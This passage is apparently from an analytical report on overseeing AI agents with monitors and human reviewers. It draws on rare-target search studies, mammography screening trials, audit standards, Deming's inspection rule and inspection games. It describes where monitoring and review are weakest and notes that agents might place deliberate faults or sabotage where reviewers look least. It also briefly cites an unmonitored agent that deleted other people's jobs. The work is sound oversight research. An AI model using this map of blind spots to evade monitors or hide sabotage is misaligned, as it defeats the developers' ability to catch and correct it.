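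In the first invented week, the monitor would flag 80 of the 100 faults, the filter would keep 64 of those, and the reviewers would recognise about 45. Without the filter, reviewers who read only the top 300 flags, which hold 60 faults, would recognise 42.

The same improvement helps most at the weakest stage. Raising the reviewer's recall by ten percentage points would catch 6.4 more faults out of 100, while raising the monitor's recall by the same amount would catch 5.6 more.

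The 70% figure has to hold for the faults in the work reviewers receive. Faults that are easy for a monitor to flag may also be easy for a person to see, so reviewers could do better on flagged work than on the faults the monitor missed. An overseer therefore needs separate figures for flagged and passed work.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with a laboratory version of baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). The proposed explanation is that people who keep answering "nothing there", and keep being right, end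 each search sooner.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) replicated the effect with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a target | Misses, Wolfe and colleagues | Misses, Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Misses, Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
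|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% or 2% | 30% (at 1%) | 31% (at 2%) | 10% (at 2%) |

Before correcting their answers, the people in the last column had missed 27% of the rarest targets. They had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. People in their experiment took less than three seconds per answer.

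Later evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond hasty key presses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the chance to correct or confirm an answer did not remove the effect in more difficult searches. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the miss rate for these cancers was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the later session. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because a working clinic differs from a study session in other ways.

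People also seem to adjust to how rare each kind of target is. Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees faked test results might likewise stay alert to them but overlook rarer problems such as sabotage.

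All these experiments involved searching images. Reviewing a code change takes longer and depends more on reasoning, so the effect there could be weaker or stronger. The mammography result is the most relevant because it comes from experts doing slow work with serious consequences.

### Why random samples suffer most

If the effect carries over to agents' work, it should be strongest in random samples of unflagged work, where faults are rarest. In the first invented week, about one in three of the top 100 flagged items is faulty, compared with one in 4,946 unflagged items. Faults in unflagged work are therefore about 50 times rarer than the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment.

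If reviewers can miss faults, a clean sample is weaker evidence that few faults remain. After 300 clean reviews, the upper limit on hidden faults is about 980 if reviewers recognise every fault they see, about 1,400 if they recognise 70%, and about 3,600 if they recognise 27%, the detection rate for the rarest items in the game.

Reviewers can also reject sound work, and when faults are this rare, a few mistaken rejections can greatly inflate the estimate. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the sound items in a random sample of 300, they will report about three faults, which implies about 990 in the pile instead of 20. A second person should therefore confirm each fault found in unflagged work, which takes little time because there are only a few.

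A reviewer who passes a faulty item usually hears nothing more about it. Months of clean samples could mean that the work is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely.

### False threats in airport screening

Airport screeners have the same problem, since real bombs almost never appear in luggage. Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When a screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that the authorities use the results to score each screener, and those whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that the inserted images make threats less rare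 and give screeners feedback that real threats are too uncommon to provide.

The evidence that inserted targets help people find real ones is promising but mixed. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in images, 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of these ordinary Ts, without raising more false alarms, when the experiment added 50 images with feedback and put a T in all or half of them. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and that it depended on how often the inserted targets matched the real ones. Eye tracking showed that students directed their attention towards features of the inserted targets rather than inspecting more letters.

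Chen and Howe compared inserted targets with double reading, giving each person the same number of images. In double reading, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. With inserted targets, one person searched each image, plus extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the extra targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing sign that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. In the other experiment, people with the extra targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds for those without, so searching the same number of images did not take both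 groups the same time.

Chen and Howe also describe two earlier studies in which bursts of frequent targets did improve discrimination, among baggage screeners and among specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer. None of this directly shows that threat image projection catches more real threats at checkpoints. Becker and colleagues mention that only as a possibility.

An overseer of AI agents could copy the method by sending reviewers some of the seeded cases used to test the monitor. Suppose 30 of the week's 300 reviews are of seeded cases and the reviewers catch 21 of them. Their recall is then about 70%, plus or minus 16 percentage points, and the margin of error falls to 8 points after four such weeks. Besides the time needed to write the cases, this takes up 30 reviews a week, which could have caught two or three real faults near the bottom of the top 300 flags.

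Seeded faults also have to resemble real ones to keep reviewers alert. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. The measured recall applies only while the seeding continues. If the overseer adds enough seeded cases to make one item in ten faulty, measures recall and then stops seeding, reviewers will probably miss a larger share of faults afterwards than they did during the test.

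### The agent's own explanation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. The risk is greater when the agent that wrote the code also explains to the reviewer why the code is right.

Researchers at the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere describe a problem they call rationale-anchored review (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). The reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, then confirms that the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. For example, if an agent writes that it removed an obsolete security check, the reviewer may confirm that the check is gone but never ask whether it was obsolete. The researchers argue that this can happen to careful reviewers with plenty of time.

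Because monitoring is offline, the monitor's score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the change. A related problem is that as agents write more of a company's tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge agents' work against standards that agents wrote.

These arguments don't come from experiments. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic AI developer from public documents and traced how ordinary variation in one part of it could weaken another. They used an AI model to suggest some of the patterns. They say that measuring how strongly explanations influence reviewers would require operational data that only developers have. In the 1996 experiments, people who felt accountable deferred less to automation. Those experiments support the broader idea of automation bias, but they long predate agents that explain their own code.

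A developer could test the idea with seeded cases, by showing some reviewers the explanation first and others only after they have recorded a verdict. With 100 cases in each group and recall near 70%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so the test could detect a large effect but not a small one.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on dividing human reading time by AI risk score comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

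Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. That implies about 1.12 readings per mammogram instead of two, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader. Radiologists also detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, according to the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

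| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the main measure of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. The comparison was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% range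 of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just under the 20% limit, so the trial met its standard. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

The result is encouraging on automation bias because radiologists who saw the software's marks found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. But the software assessed images it had not made, whereas an agent's explanation is a defense of work the agent did itself.

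In MASAI, unlike in most oversight of AI agents, at least one person read every mammogram. The software moved readers from low-risk to high-risk images but never cleared an image by itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, screening would have missed the other 12.9%. The same version gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers.

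An overseer with 300 reviews a week for 100,000 items can't copy this design, because giving every item one reader would take 333 weeks. MASAI supports going from two readers to one for low-risk work, but it provides no evidence that going from one to none is safe. The trial could also count many of the missed cancers because they were found within two years, whereas a missed fault in an agent's code may never be found.

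### Remedies and their costs

Blind review can test the monitor, and it also protects the reviewer's judgement if it hides the agent's explanation as well as the monitor's verdict. Reviewing without explanations is slower. At the speeds measured at Tencent, 90 reviews without explanations would take as long as 300 with them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast cancer screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram blind to the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional double reading, but it required two full human readings as well as the extra discussions.

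Double review of a subsample can catch faults that the first reviewer missed but, as with a second AI model, it gains less if both tend to miss the same faults. Two reviewers who each recognise 70% of faults will together catch 91% if their misses are unrelated. Evidence on how much people's misses overlap is mixed. Chen and Howe cite work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes a simple letter search in which missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again.

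In the first invented week, a second review of the top 100 flags would catch about seven more faults if misses are unrelated. Using those 100 reviews on the flags ranked 201 to 300 would catch about nine, but using them on lower-ranked flags would catch only two. Double review therefore catches slightly fewer faults than reading further down the list when the budget is 300 reviews, but it could catch more when the budget is larger.

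Double review also provides an estimate of reviewer recall without seeded cases. If one reviewer finds 24 faults and another, working separately, finds 17 of them, the second reviewer's estimated recall is about 71%. This estimate will be too high if both tend to miss the same faults. Double review can also be hard to staff. European guidelines recommend it for mammograms, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of breast radiologists makes it difficult to sustain in several countries.

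Another option is to mix flagged and unflagged items in one queue without labelling them. With the top 200 flags and 100 random unflagged items, about 16% of the queue would be faulty, so reviewers would have reason to stay alert throughout. But they would not see the monitor's reasons for its flags, and urgent flags could wait behind routine items unless the overseer took them out first. The benefit may also be smaller than one would expect from a 16% fault rate, because inserted targets help people find similar ones, and the faults a monitor misses may look different from the ones it flags.

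Fewer, longer reviews catch fewer faults when reviewers are already fairly good. The top 150 flags hold about 41 faults, so 150 reviews of double length could catch no more than that, while 300 ordinary reviews with 70% recall would catch 42. If ordinary recall were only 40%, the 300 reviews would catch 24 faults, and the longer reviews would catch more if their recall were above 58%.

More time may not raise recall, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Longer reviews of agents' work are more promising if reviewers use the extra time for checks that a short review omits, such as running the code. An overseer can test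 longer reviews on seeded cases before halving the number of reviews.

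## How far to rely on a tested monitor: rules from finance and manufacturing

An overseer who has tested a monitor and found it good will want to read less of the work it passes. Financial auditors make the same kind of decision about a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve every payment. If they test the controls and find them effective, they can check fewer payments.

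### The audit risk model

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter. Audit risk depends on three other risks. Inherent risk is how prone an entry is to material error or fraud before the company applies any controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the problem in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's checks miss it.

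The PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of the others and gives no equation. The usual one appears in aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment*, a set of notes for accountancy students:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

A separate set of US standards covers unlisted companies. These standards, as revised, still multiply inherent risk by control risk, according to TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*.

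Suppose an overseer will tolerate faults in up to 1% of unflagged work and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a pile that is worse. Setting inherent risk at 100% assumes that the pile would be over the limit without a monitor. If the overseer does not rely on the monitor, control risk is also 100%, and the human sample has to bring detection risk down to 5%. That takes 299 reviews without a fault, by the formula for clean samples. If the overseer has tested the monitor and puts control risk at 20%, detection risk can rise to 25%, because 100% × 20% × 25% = 5%, and 138 reviews without a fault are enough.

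| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 20% | 25% | 138 |
| 10% | 50% | 69 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 |

Relying on the monitor at 20% control risk saves 161 reviews. If that were the only benefit of testing the monitor, a test used for one sample would save time overall only if it took less time than 161 reviews. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring took as long as 360 reviews of 20 minutes each. A test of that length would save time only if the overseer relied on the result for at least three samples. If each review took an hour, the same test would equal 120 reviews and would save time on the first sample.

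The saving also depends on the tolerable fault rate. A limit of 1% allows 989 faults in the unflagged pile, so both invented weeks meet it, even the one in which the monitor missed 920 faults. With a limit of 0.1%, a clean sample needs 2,995 reviews if auditors don't rely on the monitor and 1,386 if they set control risk at 20%. Testing the monitor therefore saves 1,609 reviews, but the other 1,386 still take more than four weeks' budget.

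### Where the 20% comes from

Control risk here is the chance that the unflagged pile is over the limit, so it should not be calculated by subtracting the monitor's recall from 100%, which gives the share of faults the monitor misses. Suppose reviewers have read every flag and found 80 faults. The unflagged pile can then exceed the 1% limit only if the monitor's recall is below 7.5%. A monitor that catches 240 of 300 seeded cases has a recall of 80% on those cases, so if they were representative, control risk would be close to zero. An overseer who sets control risk at 20% is therefore mostly expressing doubt about whether real faults resemble the seeded ones, and has to judge that without a formula.

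Accountants measure how well a control works differently, by how often people deviate from it. In the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, a tolerable deviation rate might be 5% or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more otherwise. Those limits don't suit a monitor's error rate across all work. In the first invented week, a monitor that never flagged anything would be wrong about only 0.1% of items, while the actual monitor is wrong about 1%. The relevant rate is the share of faulty items the actual monitor misses, which is 20% and would fail either limit.

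Setting control risk too high wastes reviews, but setting it too low is worse because the sample is then too small to catch the problem. For example, an overseer might assume a control risk of 20% and read 138 items. If the monitor in fact gives no protection, the risk of accepting a bad pile is 25% instead of the intended 5%.

Accounting researchers have for decades criticised a weakness in the formula that remains even when its inputs are right. The 5% is the chance that a pile is bad and passes the sample, not the chance that a pile is bad once it has passed. With control risk at 20%, 80% of piles are within the limit, and 5% are over it but pass a sample of 138. Even if every acceptable pile passed, 5 in 85 of the piles that passed would be bad, or 5.9%. Getting that down to 5% takes 156 clean reviews. The difference is small here, but it grows with the control risk. In the first row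 of the table, the overseer has assumed that every pile is bad, so no clean sample could show otherwise.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can check every item and still miss a misstatement, but says good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The experiments on rare targets cast doubt on whether the same is true of AI oversight. If reviewers recognise only 70% of faults, the two samples grow from 299 and 138 to 427 and 198.

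### When an auditor may use someone else's work

An internal audit department is a closer parallel to an AI monitor than a simple control such as an approval rule, because its staff use judgement when they test the company's controls. The outside auditor can use their work to reduce the amount of checking but remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of internal control, how much of other people's work an auditor may use depends on how competent and objective those people are. An auditor should not use the work of people who lack either quality, however strong they are in the other.

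Seeded tests and blind re-judging measure a monitor's competence. Objectivity is harder to establish. The developer's belief that a trusted monitor is not working against it is about the monitor's objectivity, and high recall on seeded cases does not prove that belief. AS 2605, reprinted in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, offers some practical signs of objectivity in internal auditors. It directs the auditor to ask whom they report to, and whether company policy keeps them from auditing areas where their relatives hold important positions or where they recently worked. A monitor from the same model family as the agent raises a similar concern, since related models tend to share errors. An overseer can also ask who can change the monitor's instructions, and whether those people include the team whose agents it screens.

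The PCAOB also limits reliance according to what is being audited. Auditors should do more of their own testing as the amounts, the risk of misstatement and the subjectivity of the evidence increase. When the amounts are material and either the risk or the subjectivity is high, as with major accounting estimates, the internal auditors' work cannot replace the auditor's own tests. For small, low-risk matters with objective evidence, such as whether the company really bought a piece of equipment, the auditor may decide that direct testing is unnecessary.

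A monitor can check objectively whether an agent's code change touched only the files named in the request. Whether an experiment supports the conclusion in its write-up takes more judgement, so people should read a larger share of the write-ups that the monitor passes. The PCAOB also considers controls more likely to fail against fraud than against error, which would justify relying less on a monitor's verdicts about sabotage than on its verdicts about ordinary mistakes.

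### Re-performance and direct tests

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people about the control, watching it operate, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results. Asking people is never sufficient alone, and asking a monitor to explain its verdict is closest to this method. Re-judging the work without seeing the monitor's verdict is re-performance.

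When external auditors use internal auditors' work, the PCAOB requires them to test some of it. They can examine items the internal auditors examined, or similar items the internal auditors did not. An overseer who copied this would re-judge some items the monitor had checked and read others it had skipped, such as traffic outside its sample.

To find work that never reached the monitor, auditors need to sample from a source other than the monitor's log. The PCAOB points out that sampling a company's recorded sales cannot reveal a sale that nobody recorded, so the auditor should sample shipping documents and check that each shipment appears in the accounts. For AI agents, auditors could similarly draw jobs at random from a computing cluster's own records and look for each one in the monitor's log. This check could have exposed the unmonitored agent at Anthropic before it deleted other people's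 jobs.

Under two further rules in AS 2201, neither testing a control nor checking the accounts can replace the other. An auditor who finds no errors in the accounts cannot conclude from this that the control works, and has to test it directly. Likewise, a sample of unflagged work could be clean even with a useless monitor, if the agents happened to make few faults. The second rule requires the auditor to check some of the accounts however low the control risk is. An accountant therefore could not accept the result in the table above that a control risk of 5% requires no human sample.

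It takes less evidence to show that a control is failing than to show that it works. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of faults. If the monitor misses three of ten seeded faults, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a monitor that good would do so badly only about 1% of the time. If it catches all ten, it could plausibly still be catching as few as 74% of faults in general. An overseer can therefore stop relying on a monitor after a short test, but should start relying on it only after a long test.

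ISA 610, the international counterpart of AS 2605, also makes reliance depend on the internal auditors' competence and objectivity, and restricts it where judgement or risk is high. It adds the condition that the internal auditors work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control, and it requires the outside auditor to re-perform some of their work. For a monitor, the added condition would cover matters such as version records, a fixed test procedure and a log of every change to its instructions.

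These rules are in force but were written for people. The PCAOB's amendments to AS 2201, which take effect on 15 December 2026, change a paragraph on planning and add a new paragraph, but leave the rules on using other people's work unchanged. The IIA (2026), the professional body for internal auditors, complained to the PCAOB in August that AS 2605 is substantially the text adopted in 2003, whereas ISA 610 was revised in 2013, and that AS 2605 provides no way to evaluate evidence produced with AI tools. The PCAOB had not listed the use of internal auditors among its possible priorities. The IIA has an interest in auditors relying more on its members, and it wants competence and objectivity to be judged by compliance with its own standards. Its complaint about AI still matters to anyone applying these rules to a model, because they include no guidance on judging a model's objectivity.

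### How the PCAOB picks audits to inspect

The PCAOB also inspects audit firms, every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors can't review every audit, and the firm has no say in which ones they choose. They choose most of the audits they review for signs of higher risk, such as the company's industry or problems the firm has had before, and they choose some at random.

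The two methods serve different purposes, as targeted and random reviews of agents' work do. Suppose inspectors choose 40 audits by risk and find 16 deficient, then choose ten at random and find one. The combined rate of 34% reflects how the inspectors chose audits more than the quality of the firm's work. The random audits give a fairer estimate, 10%, but with only ten of them the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A small random share can't measure quality precisely in one year, but the results can add up to a usable estimate over several. Random selection also means that no audit is certain to escape inspection because it looks routine.

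### Deming's all-or-none rule

The audit risk model starts from a risk the overseer is willing to accept. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, started from cost. His rule concerns a factory that buys parts and has to decide whether to inspect them before assembly. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of repairing the product if a faulty part gets into it, and p the share of parts that are faulty. Inspecting a part costs k₁. Leaving it uninspected costs p × k₂ on average. The factory should therefore

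inspect every part if p > k₁ / k₂, and none if p < k₁ / k₂.

When p is known, inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest choice, because inspection saves more than it costs either for every part in the batch or for none of them.

If a review of agents' work costs one hour and an escaped fault costs 50 hours, the threshold is 2%.

| Work in the first invented week | Fault rate | Hours to read all of it | Hours of repairs if nobody reads it |
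|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 flags | 35% | 100 | 1,750 |
| Next 200 flags | 12.5% | 200 | 1,250 |
| Last 779 flags | 2.6% | 779 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged work | 0.02% | 98,921 | 1,000 |

The rule supports reviewing every band of flags but none of the unflagged work. It doesn't account for a fixed budget, so with 300 reviews available, it is mainly useful for showing that the developer would gain by paying for 779 more.

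The gain from the last band is small, and it disappears if reviewers catch only 70% of the faults in the items they read. Each faulty item they read then saves only 35 hours on average, so the threshold rises to 2.9% and the last 779 flags no longer qualify.

The answer also depends heavily on how much time an escaped fault would lose, which developers may know poorly. If one escaped fault in a thousand causes a loss of 100,000 hours and the rest lose 50 each, the average loss is about 150 hours and the threshold falls to 0.7%. Work in which a fault could do that much damage needs its own calculation. For a change whose failure would lose 10,000 hours, the threshold is 0.01%, low enough to justify reading every such change even if the monitor passes it. The PCAOB similarly has financial auditors set aside the items for which they can't accept any sampling risk, examine all of those, and sample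 only from the rest.

### Why the rule still needs samples

Deming's rule needs a known and stable fault rate, and for unflagged work only sampling can supply one. An overseer therefore has a reason to read some unflagged work at random, although the reasoning above implies never doing so. Flagged bands don't need this extra sampling, because reviewing them already reveals their fault rates.

Suppose an escaped fault wastes 200 hours, which makes the threshold 0.5%. Under the rule, the overseer should then read none of the unflagged work in the first invented week, when 0.02% of it is faulty, and all of it in the second, when 0.93% is. An overseer who sees only flagged work cannot tell which case applies. The current budget is too small to read all the unflagged work, so in practice the overseer would respond to the second case by holding back the work and repairing the monitor.

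Deming limited the rule in a similar way. It gives a clear answer if even the worst batch has a defect rate below the threshold, or if even the best has one above it. When some batches are above the threshold and others below it, the average rate is a poor guide. He also recommended that factories that had stopped inspecting still examine some deliveries for information.

Stability matters so much because it helps determine whether sampling is useful. If every item has the same known chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the number of faults in a sample gives no information about the items outside it. Sampling is useful only when the rate is unknown or changing, and with AI agents it is usually both.

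### Switching between levels of inspection

Manufacturers deal with changing fault rates through acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on how many sampled items are faulty. Rules based on the supplier's recent record determine when inspection becomes stricter or more lenient.

Under the widely used standard ISO 2859-1, inspection begins at a normal level. If inspectors reject two out of five consecutive lots, they move to tightened inspection, which usually allows fewer faults in a sample of the same size. They return to normal inspection after accepting five lots in a row. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting the product until the supplier has improved its process. After a long run of accepted lots, a supplier with steady production can move to reduced inspection, which uses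 smaller samples, but one rejected lot ends it. Under skip-lot inspection, the buyer accepts some lots from a supplier with a very good record without sampling them.

Accounting has a looser version of this. The PCAOB lets auditors reduce their testing of a control in later years if earlier results were good and the control has not changed, but they should vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. The two fields also share sampling methods. An ISO document on audit sampling, listed in iTeh's *ISO/TC 69/SC 5/WG 10*, applies one set of sampling plans to batches of products, operations of an internal control and accounting entries.

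A developer could adapt the levels to an AI monitor as follows.

| Level | What triggers it | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The monitor passes a seeded test with the current agents | Reads a random sample of unflagged work and repeats seeded tests weekly |
| Tightened | An update to the monitor or agents, a new threshold or filter, a failed seeded test, a confirmed fault in unflagged work or a sharp change in the flag rate | Sets control risk back to 100% and reads the larger sample until the monitor passes again |
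| Reduced | A long run of clean results with no such changes | Reads a smaller random sample, but never none |
| Suspended | Repeated failures at the tightened level | Stops relying on the monitor and holds back work that no person has read |

The number of failures needed to trigger a change has to suit the sample. Suppose reviewers read 30 unflagged items a week and count a week as failed if they find a fault. Under the conditions of the second invented week, the manufacturers' rule of two failures in five would trigger tightened inspection within the first five weeks only 36% of the time. A one-failure rule would do so 75% of the time. Under the conditions of the first week, the one-failure rule would tighten inspection unnecessarily in about 3% of five-week periods, which is a small drawback.

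Seeded tests can react faster. Suppose the overseer draws 30 seeded cases a week from a large bank and tightens inspection if the monitor catches fewer than 20. A monitor with a recall of 80% would fail by chance about once in 39 weeks. If its recall fell to 60%, it would have a 71% chance of failing in the first week and a 91% chance of failing within two weeks. The seeded test can detect only a drop in recall on the kinds of fault it contains, so a fault found in unflagged work still needs to trigger tighter inspection too.

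The ISO document's sampling plans have two stages, a design that iTeh's summary recommends when inspection is expensive. An overseer could read 30 unflagged items, then stop if all were sound or read 270 more if any were faulty. This would take an average of 32 reviews in the first invented week and 96 in the second. Most of the extra hours would go to weeks when something was wrong.

### What counts as a change

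The PCAOB allows an auditor to treat an automated control as still effective without retesting it if the control has not changed since the last test and the company's procedures for changing programs are sound. After some time, the auditor has to test the control again to establish a new baseline.

This could save an overseer many tests, but a program can fail without being changed. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and stops working properly if negative amounts start to appear. The same can happen to a monitor whenever the agents change. Its model and instructions may be identical to last month's, but if a new agent writes longer code or makes a new kind of mistake, the old test result may no longer hold. So an update to the agents should trigger a new test, as an update to the monitor does.

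A developer also needs a reliable record of changes for the triggers to work. Under an auditor's rules, Anthropic could not have relied on an earlier test after any of its unmeasured changes to its second-stage filters.

### Where the analogies break

Factories and accounts departments change slowly compared with AI developers. Older versions of the manufacturing standard required ten accepted lots in a row before inspectors could reduce their samples. If each week's work is a lot and the agents or the monitor change every eight weeks, no monitor would ever qualify. The overseer could treat each day's work as a lot, but ten accepted days are weaker evidence than ten accepted weeks unless the samples are just as large. Skip-lot inspection transfers worst, because the week an overseer skips may be the first after an update.

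AI faults can also cluster, because an agent's misunderstanding can affect everything it produces in a session, and a flaw in a new model can appear in thousands of sessions at once. Randomly sampling individual items from a pile still gives a fair estimate for that pile. But if reviewers read ten items from each of 30 sessions, and the items in a session are all sound or all faulty, 300 reviews provide only as much information as 30. If the reviewers find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is then about 10% instead of 1%.

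When faults cluster in time, it matters when the overseer samples. Suppose a bad update makes 5% of items faulty for one week and there are no faults in the other 49. That is 5,000 faults, the same total as 100 a week for 50 weeks. An overseer who did all the sampling in one week out of ten would probably miss the bad week. Reviewing 30 unflagged items every week would give about a 79% chance of finding a fault in the bad week, if the monitor passed most of the faulty items. Steady sampling is therefore more useful when faults come in bursts, and the weeks after an update should get the most sampling.

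The audit risk model has a related problem, because it multiplies inherent risk by control risk as if the two were unrelated. Suppose half of the agents' work is routine, with both risks at 10%, and half is difficult, with both at 90%. Each risk averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Multiplying the risks for each type of work first gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%, so an overseer who used the averages would badly underestimate the risk. Difficult work probably raises both risks, since an agent is more likely to get it wrong and a weaker monitor is less likely to notice. The overseer can reduce this error by setting control risk separately for each type of work and testing the monitor on the difficult types first.

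## Choosing audits when the audited party can adapt

Deming's rule and the audit risk model treat the fault rate as a property of the work, like the share of bad parts in a delivery. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an audited party that knows or guesses how the overseer assigns reviews might place deliberate faults where reviewers look least. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing how to verify arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

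### The inspection game

An inspection game has two players. The inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the inspectee has rules to follow and something to gain by breaking them. For AI agents, a violation is a deliberate fault. Suppose that an undetected violation gains the inspectee b, a detected one costs it d, and obeying the rules brings zero. If the chance of detection is p, a violation is worth on average

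(1 − p) × b − p × d.

This is zero or less, so that violating doesn't pay, when

p ≥ b / (b + d).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, a 10% chance of detection is enough. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance has to be 50%.

The inspector has incentives too. Suppose an inspection takes one hour and finds any violation, and an undetected violation loses the inspector 50 hours. If the inspectee never violated, the inspector would save time by never inspecting, and then the inspectee would gain by violating. No fixed choice is stable, so both act at random. The inspector inspects 10% of the time, which makes the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying. The inspectee violates 2% of the time, because at that rate an inspection saves an average of one hour, the same time it takes. This 2% is the threshold in Deming's rule, but here the inspectee's choices keep the fault rate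 at that threshold.

The inspector can do better by announcing the 10% rate and sticking to it. The inspectee then has no reason to violate, and violations fall from 2% to zero with the same number of inspections. In practice, the inspector would choose a rate slightly above 10% so that the inspectee strictly prefers to comply. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces it to a 1966 paper by Maschler.

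The hard part is keeping to the inspection rate. If deterrence works, inspections find no violations, and a manager who judges them by the violations they find will want to do fewer. Once the inspectee expects that cut, it again has an incentive to violate.

### When the inspectee can count inspections

Dresher studied an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a longer period while the inspectee watches and counts them. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for a five-day week, the inspectee wants to violate once, and the gain and loss are again 1 and 9. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect on each of the first four days with probability 1/14 and on Friday with probability 10/14.

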